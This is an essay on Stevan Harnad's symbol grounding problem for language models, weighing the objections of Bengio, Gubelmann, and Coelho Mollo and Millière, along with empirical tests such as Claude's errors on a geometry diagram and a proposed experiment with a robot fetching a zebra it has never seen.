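*Universal grammar* is the linguist Noam Chomsky's name for rules that all languages share and that he thinks children are born with. Children couldn't have learned these rules from correction, the argument goes, because nobody breaks them. Chomsky has also suggested that the rules may be limits on thought. Harnad's example is "John is easy to please Mary". He says it doesn't express a thought, while "John is eager to please Mary" and "John is easy to please" do, and perhaps that is why it sounds wrong.

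Harnad's hunch is that people don't write what they can't think, so their text leaves out whatever would break the laws of thought. A model trained on enough of that text would learn to leave out the same things, and so pick up some of those laws without having any thoughts. He calls this idea "a long shot, but maybe not completely empty".

But the last two steps work equally well if the rules have nothing to do with thought. A model trained on text without certain errors will tend to avoid them, whether people avoid them because they are unthinkable or because of some quirk of grammar. A model can also follow the rules and still produce nonsense, such as "The mat drank Tuesday", which breaks none of them.

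The example is also doubtful. Most readers of "John is easy to please Mary" can probably guess that it means John finds it easy to please Mary. Harnad says that people writing in a second language sometimes make errors in universal grammar by carrying over settings from their first, and these writers presumably have a thought in mind. He could reply that these settings vary between languages and that only the fixed rules limit thought. Researchers could test that reply by collecting sentences that break the fixed rules and asking readers, separately, what the writer meant. If the readers mostly agreed, the thought was thinkable even though the sentence broke a rule.

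If a model trained on an artificial language that breaks the rules learned it as easily as a real language, that would support Harnad's view that GPT avoids such errors for purely statistical reasons, but it wouldn't show why people avoid them.

### The bet on a model-written dictionary

In his most testable prediction, Harnad bets that a dictionary written by GPT-4, with much longer definitions, would still have a minimal grounding set of about the usual size. If he is right, this wouldn't explain GPT-4's fluency, but it would show that the size of the set doesn't depend on lexicographers keeping definitions short.

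To settle the question, someone would give a model a list of content words, have it define each one using only content words from the list, and estimate the smallest set that breaks every loop. Harnad may well be wrong, because longer definitions add arrows to the network, which can create loops but can't remove any. In the six-word dictionary above, a reader could start from "animal" and "stripe". If longer definitions made "animal", "alive" and "zebra" each depend on the other two, the reader would need to know two of those three words, as well as "stripe" or "line", and the minimal grounding set would grow from two words to three.

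If a model only adds words to ordinary definitions, the set can only grow or stay the same size. Harnad could still win if the added words were mostly basic ones that the reader would need anyway. A model might choose such words when asked to write for beginners but not when asked to write for experts, so a test would need to change the length of the definitions and keep the other instructions the same. Harnad would win if the set was about as large with two hundred words per definition as with ten.

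## Whether sensors, robot bodies or text itself could ground a language model

Yoshua Bengio, whose institute hosted the Mila talk, disagreed with it, and Harnad reports three of his objections in the dialogue. Bengio said that GPT does have understanding, but of a different kind. He also said that the methods behind its verbal ability were already being applied to sensor input and would probably be applied to movement too. Finally, he suggested that people can understand some content words through their use. Harnad summarizes each objection briefly in his own words, so Bengio may have argued for them more fully.

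Earlier in the dialogue Harnad tells GPT-4 that there is no evidence of more than one kind of understanding, and that the human kind is both grounded and felt. The dispute is partly about the word "understanding", since Bengio could accept that GPT feels nothing and can't pick out a cat, and still want to use the word for what it does with text.

Harnad concedes more about use. He agrees that the symbols of mathematics get their meaning from use, since a proof holds whether or not anyone interprets its symbols. He also says that Bengio may be right about some content words, but adds that use is no substitute for knowing the referent, at least in a model of human thought. These concessions are consistent with step 3 of his argument, which is about how people learn what words refer to, but they imply that a system with no grounding might still understand a few of its words.

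### The robot that looks up "cat"

Harnad answers Bengio's point about sensors at much greater length. He treats it as a form of *top-down grounding*, the proposal to train a language model on text first and then ground it by attaching cameras, arms and wheels. He thinks the idea is incoherent, and to show why, he asks GPT-4 to imagine two parts inside one head. One part is a robot that has learned to recognise cats, handle them and call them "cat". The other is a language model that already has "small felid" as one of a cat's features, which the robot doesn't know. The example raises the question of which part is teaching the other.

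GPT-4 suggests that the model and the robot teach each other, with the model supplying concepts and context and the robot supplying experience of actual cats. Harnad calls this "ecumenical" but still incoherent, because GPT-4 hasn't explained what becomes associated with what. In his view, the robot can only consult the model as it would an encyclopedia. If the robot has already grounded the words in a description of felids, it can learn from the description what a felid is. The robot passes no grounding back to the model, so the model's vocabulary stays ungrounded. GPT-4 then agrees that the comparison with a dictionary is apt.

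A colleague of Harnad's put the opposing case in *Can ChatGPT Be Grounded Top-Down?*, another published session with ChatGPT. The colleague, who suspects Harnad of a lack of imagination, suggests that a chatbot with a robot body might learn to link the essential words of the dictionary to things in the world. It could learn how objects behave from unlabelled video, using a system such as V-JEPA, and then handle them. Harnad replies that a robot has no "entities" to link words to until it has learned by trial and error to tell one kind of thing from another. Until it has grounded about a thousand words that way, he argues, a language model in its head is as useless "as a bible to a baby", and the engineers may as well leave it out.

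Harnad then challenges ChatGPT to say how a language model could help such a robot start learning from descriptions sooner. ChatGPT suggests, among other things, that the model could direct the robot's attention to things worth exploring and point out features it had missed. Harnad objects that these are all tutoring *by* a language model, not grounding *in* one. That is true, but the suggestions still answer his question, which was how the model could help the robot.

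Harnad is right that a description of felids can't help a robot that hasn't grounded the words in it, but that doesn't mean the robot has to ground the words before it acquires the description. If someone memorised a whole Chinese dictionary without understanding it, and a friend then used examples to teach them what the words in a minimal grounding set refer to, they could work out the rest from the definitions they had memorised. The grounding would still spread from the first thousand words to the others, as Harnad says it must, even though the definitions came first. He comes close to accepting this when he writes that the minimal grounding sets inside a language model are useless until the robot's direct grounding initialises them, since they would presumably be useful afterwards.

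A model that handles both images and text also doesn't need two parts with separate vocabularies. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how engineers train models on images and text together. The model turns both into lists of numbers, called vectors, and learns to predict whether a picture and a caption belong together. Pictures of cats and captions about cats end up with similar vectors. Such a model has one internal code, shaped by both the pictures and the words, so there is no second vocabulary that has to be taught.

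Matching pictures to captions isn't direct grounding in Harnad's sense, because the model doesn't do anything with cats. But engineers could train the same network to control a robot arm, and correct it when it grabs a cat by the tail or picks up a chicken instead. If it learned to find cats, handle them gently and name them, it would have done with "cat" what the castaway does with "edible mushroom". Harnad's example of a world of apples and oranges gives no reason to deny that the word would then be grounded for the network, whatever text it had been trained on beforehand.

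Harnad's remaining objection is that such a system would be a toy, able to do only a few things in a small world. He raises this objection in *Can Toy Robotic Capacities Make Top-Down Meet Bottom-Up?*, which discusses a video by the robotics company Figure of a robot that used OpenAI's technology to see, talk and handle objects. Harnad calls the robot ungrounded, but having few grounded words is a different problem from being grounded in the wrong direction. He also says that grounding proceeds category by category, which implies that a system could ground some of its words and not others.

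### Tools and explanations

Harnad thinks that people who propose combining robots with language models are confusing two projects. AI, as he uses the term, aims to build useful tools, while *cognitive modelling* tries to explain the mechanism of human thought. He says a robot with a language model inside it could only be AI. Children don't start out with most of the internet in memory, so a machine that did would be a strange model of how they learn to talk.

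That may be true, but it's hard to reconcile with T3, Harnad's own test of whether someone has explained human capacities. T3 depends on what a robot can do over a lifetime, not on how it came to do it. Harnad accepts this in his post about the Figure robot, where he writes that the robot *would* have grounded T3 capacity if it could do the same kind of thing with anything it can talk about.

Harnad also gives a reason to think such a robot could help explain human thought. There are many ways to imitate a fragment of human ability, such as playing chess, and most of them may have nothing to do with how people do it. There should be far fewer ways to reproduce all of it. If so, a hybrid that passed T3 would be a good candidate for a model of human thought, unless Harnad added a requirement about how it developed. His argument therefore supports only the weaker claim that a jointly trained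 system might have learned its words very differently from a child, not that joint training can't ground them.

### Meaning as correct use

Reto Gubelmann, a philosopher and computational linguist in Zurich, takes Bengio's remark about use much further. In *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (2024), he argues that language models have no grounding problem to solve.

He begins with a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two people on separate islands send each other messages by telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, then cuts in and impersonates one of the islanders. Bender and Koller say the octopus will give itself away when the other islander reports a bear attack and asks how to fight off the bear with sticks, because it has never connected the word "stick" with actual sticks.

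Gubelmann replies that most people would give poor advice about bears too, and nobody concludes that they don't understand English. He then adds a second pair of islanders, who are experts at fending off bears and talk about nothing else. An octopus that listened to them for long enough could give excellent advice without ever having encountered a stick.

Gubelmann says that anyone who still thinks the octopus lacks something has a philosophical worry, not an engineering one. He traces the worry to the theory that the mind is a computer running on an inner language of symbols. That theory has to explain how the symbols connect to the world, which is the problem Harnad's 1990 paper addressed. Gubelmann thinks public languages like English are different. He favours *pragmatic* theories, on which words have meaning because a community has norms for using them correctly, and no mapping from words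 to things is necessary. In his view, the grounding problem would apply to language models only if they had an inner language of symbols or if meaning consisted in mapping words to things, and he rejects both.

In *GPT on Gubelmann on Harnad on Symbol Grounding* (2025), Harnad prepares to comment on a talk by Gubelmann at Mila. He asks GPT to summarise Gubelmann's paper, then asks whether Gubelmann is talking about AI or cognitive modelling, adding that meaning and understanding belong to cognitive modelling. GPT answers that Gubelmann is talking about AI, and supplies most of the rebuttal that follows. Harnad doesn't correct GPT when it misreads his abbreviation for cognitive modelling, "CM", as "Cognition & Meaning" and so turns a distinction between two research projects into a rule that tools have no meaning.

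GPT also accuses Gubelmann of assuming that a system must understand if it converses successfully. Gubelmann (2024) denies this in workshop slides. He sees no limit in principle to what language models can do with language, but says that on the pragmatic view they don't understand meaning. Harnad agrees, and his argument doesn't require the octopus to fail. He and Gubelmann disagree about whether the models lack understanding because they have no connection to referents.

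Harnad replies briefly that understanding words requires the capacity to detect and interact with the referents of at least a minimal grounding set. This restates his position without showing what is wrong with Gubelmann's. He could have argued that the norms for using "cat" include calling a cat a cat when one walks in. Someone who could discuss cats at length but never recognise one, by sight, touch or any other means, would break the norms of use as well as lack a referent. If that's right, a pragmatic theory needs something very like direct grounding for at least some words.

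Gubelmann thinks that even if the grounding problem were real, a robot body wouldn't help. He points out that Searle had already considered putting the Chinese Room inside a robot's head. The incoming symbols would come from sensors, but Searle would still not understand them. Harnad replies that Searle can't take a robot's place the way he can take a program's. Who is right hardly matters for grounding, because the robot would still find a cat and pick it up with Searle inside. Whether Searle feels any understanding is a separate question.

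### Whether human feedback connects a model to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that language models face a version of Harnad's problem, which they call the *vector grounding problem* because the models compute with vectors rather than symbols. Unlike Harnad, they think a model could solve it with text alone.

They distinguish five things that people call grounding, and argue that the one at issue is *referential* grounding, which connects a system's internal states to things in the world, rather than *sensorimotor* grounding. In their view, a state can refer to something if the right causal history links the two. They think some language models acquire such a history through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely.

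If a model keeps writing that dolphins are fish, and people who know better keep marking it down, it will eventually write that they are mammals. It does so partly because dolphins are mammals, since otherwise those people would have marked it differently. Facts about dolphins have influenced the model through people, although it has had no direct contact with dolphins. By contrast, a model that learns which pictures go with which captions may only have learned another set of correlations. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore conclude that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding, though they don't claim that the models understand anything.

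Harnad commented on the paper, then discussed human feedback, in an August 2023 interview, The Gradient Podcast's *Stevan Harnad* (2023). In the later *Language Writ Large*, he grants that GPT-4 learned partly from corrective feedback, as the castaway did, but without sensorimotor input. The castaway's corrections come from the mushrooms themselves, whereas GPT-4's come from people and concern its sentences. This suggests he would say that the people who know about dolphins have the grounding and the model is borrowing it.

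Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept almost all of that. They ask whether the model's states are *about* dolphins, and borrowing might be enough for that, since most people's use of the word "dolphin" depends heavily on what biologists told them. Harnad asks whether the model can tell a dolphin from a shark and act accordingly, which no amount of feedback on its sentences will show. A text-only model might therefore have referential grounding in their sense and no grounding in his.

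After their paper's final publication, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that models have since become more multimodal and that fine-tuning matters more to what they can do, so their argument applies to more systems. But Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, maintains that the problem remains unsolved. He argues that when someone describes an internal state as carrying information about cats, they have connected it to a description of cats, not to cats. This seems too strong, since it would apply equally to any description of what goes on in a brain. It also has less force against Harnad's version of grounding, because a robot that feeds a cat is connected to the cat however anyone describes the robot's internal states.

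Harnad's own position has barely changed. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, posted in December 2025, he restates the teacher/learner asymmetry and still lists language models alongside dictionaries and textbooks.

### Looking for what the text leaves out

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that a lack of grounding doesn't automatically rule out a language model as a model of the mind, because informed people disagree about how much grounding matters to human meaning. It proposes making the dispute more empirical by looking for measurable differences between the concepts of grounded and ungrounded systems. If there are none, there is little basis for saying that grounding matters. If there are some, data from people should eventually show which system is the better model.

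One method is to ask people how strongly they associate a word with, say, taste or hand movements, on a scale such as 0 to 5, and then ask a model the same question. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites work by Xu and colleagues suggesting that models struggle with these judgments when given a word on its own, as one would expect if they lacked something that people get from their senses. But the article also cites Wu and colleagues, who found that models improved substantially after further training on some of the human ratings.

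That improvement makes the ratings harder to interpret, because it came from exposure to more of what people report, not from tasting or touching anything. A model could learn that people associate "lemon" strongly with taste and still be unable to tell a lemon from a lime. So while low scores are mild evidence that ordinary text leaves something out, high scores would not be evidence of grounding in Harnad's sense.

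Text-only models can be useful to cognitive science even if Harnad is right about them. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study by Xu and colleagues, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) say that language models can help distinguish what people learn through language from what they learn through their senses. A model trained only on text is a convenient comparison because it has no direct grounding.

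Harnad has run a small test on a model that accepts images. In *LLMs Struggle With Images; Users Struggle With Prompts*, he shows Claude a diagram of two triangles and asks for an angle marked with a question mark. The larger triangle, ABC, has a right angle at B and an angle of 40° at A. The line BC continues to a point D, a point E lies on AC, and marks show that CE and CD are equal in length. The angle he asks for is AED, which lies outside the smaller triangle, CED.

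Claude first answers 50°, which is the angle at C in the larger triangle. Harnad labels the points, prompts it to identify the second triangle, and points out the marks for equal length. Claude then answers 25°, the angle at E inside the smaller triangle. After more description, it gets 155° by subtracting 25° from the 180° of the straight line CEA. Harnad says that free versions of Gemini and GPT had also failed, and compares the exchange to describing geometry to a blind person.

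The test shows that a model can accept an image without seeing what is in it. But it used one diagram and an unspecified version of Claude, and a person who overlooked the marks could make similar mistakes. When Claude did reason successfully, it relied on Harnad's verbal description, which would have been enough without the picture. At the end Claude attributes its errors to a lack of "spatial grounding", but Harnad had suggested that explanation earlier, so Claude's statement adds little evidence.

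### What would change Harnad's mind

In an online discussion of the podcast, a commenter complained that nothing a language model could do would convince Harnad that it understands, so there was no point in arguing with him. Someone writing as Harnad, apparently Harnad himself, replied that he could be convinced empirically if the model were grounded in the capacity to pass T3, for a lifetime if necessary.

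The commenter is right about models that only produce text. Harnad believes a program could pass T2 and still understand nothing, so better conversation can't change his mind. The reply is right that his view can be tested, but nobody will see the result soon, and he dismisses anything much short of that test as a toy.

A smaller test could give evidence earlier, and Harnad's definition of a zebra as a striped, horse-shaped animal suggests one. Engineers could train a robot's network on text that describes zebras, and on pictures and handling of horses and striped objects, but never show it a zebra or let it handle one. They would then put a toy zebra among other toy animals and ask the robot to fetch it. To rule out a lucky guess, they would repeat this with many other animals, and with a second robot whose training text left out the descriptions. If only the first robot reliably fetched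 the right animals, words it had learned from text would be guiding how it acted on things it had never encountered. Harnad could still call the robot a toy, but he would have trouble saying that its language model was only a reference book for the robot.
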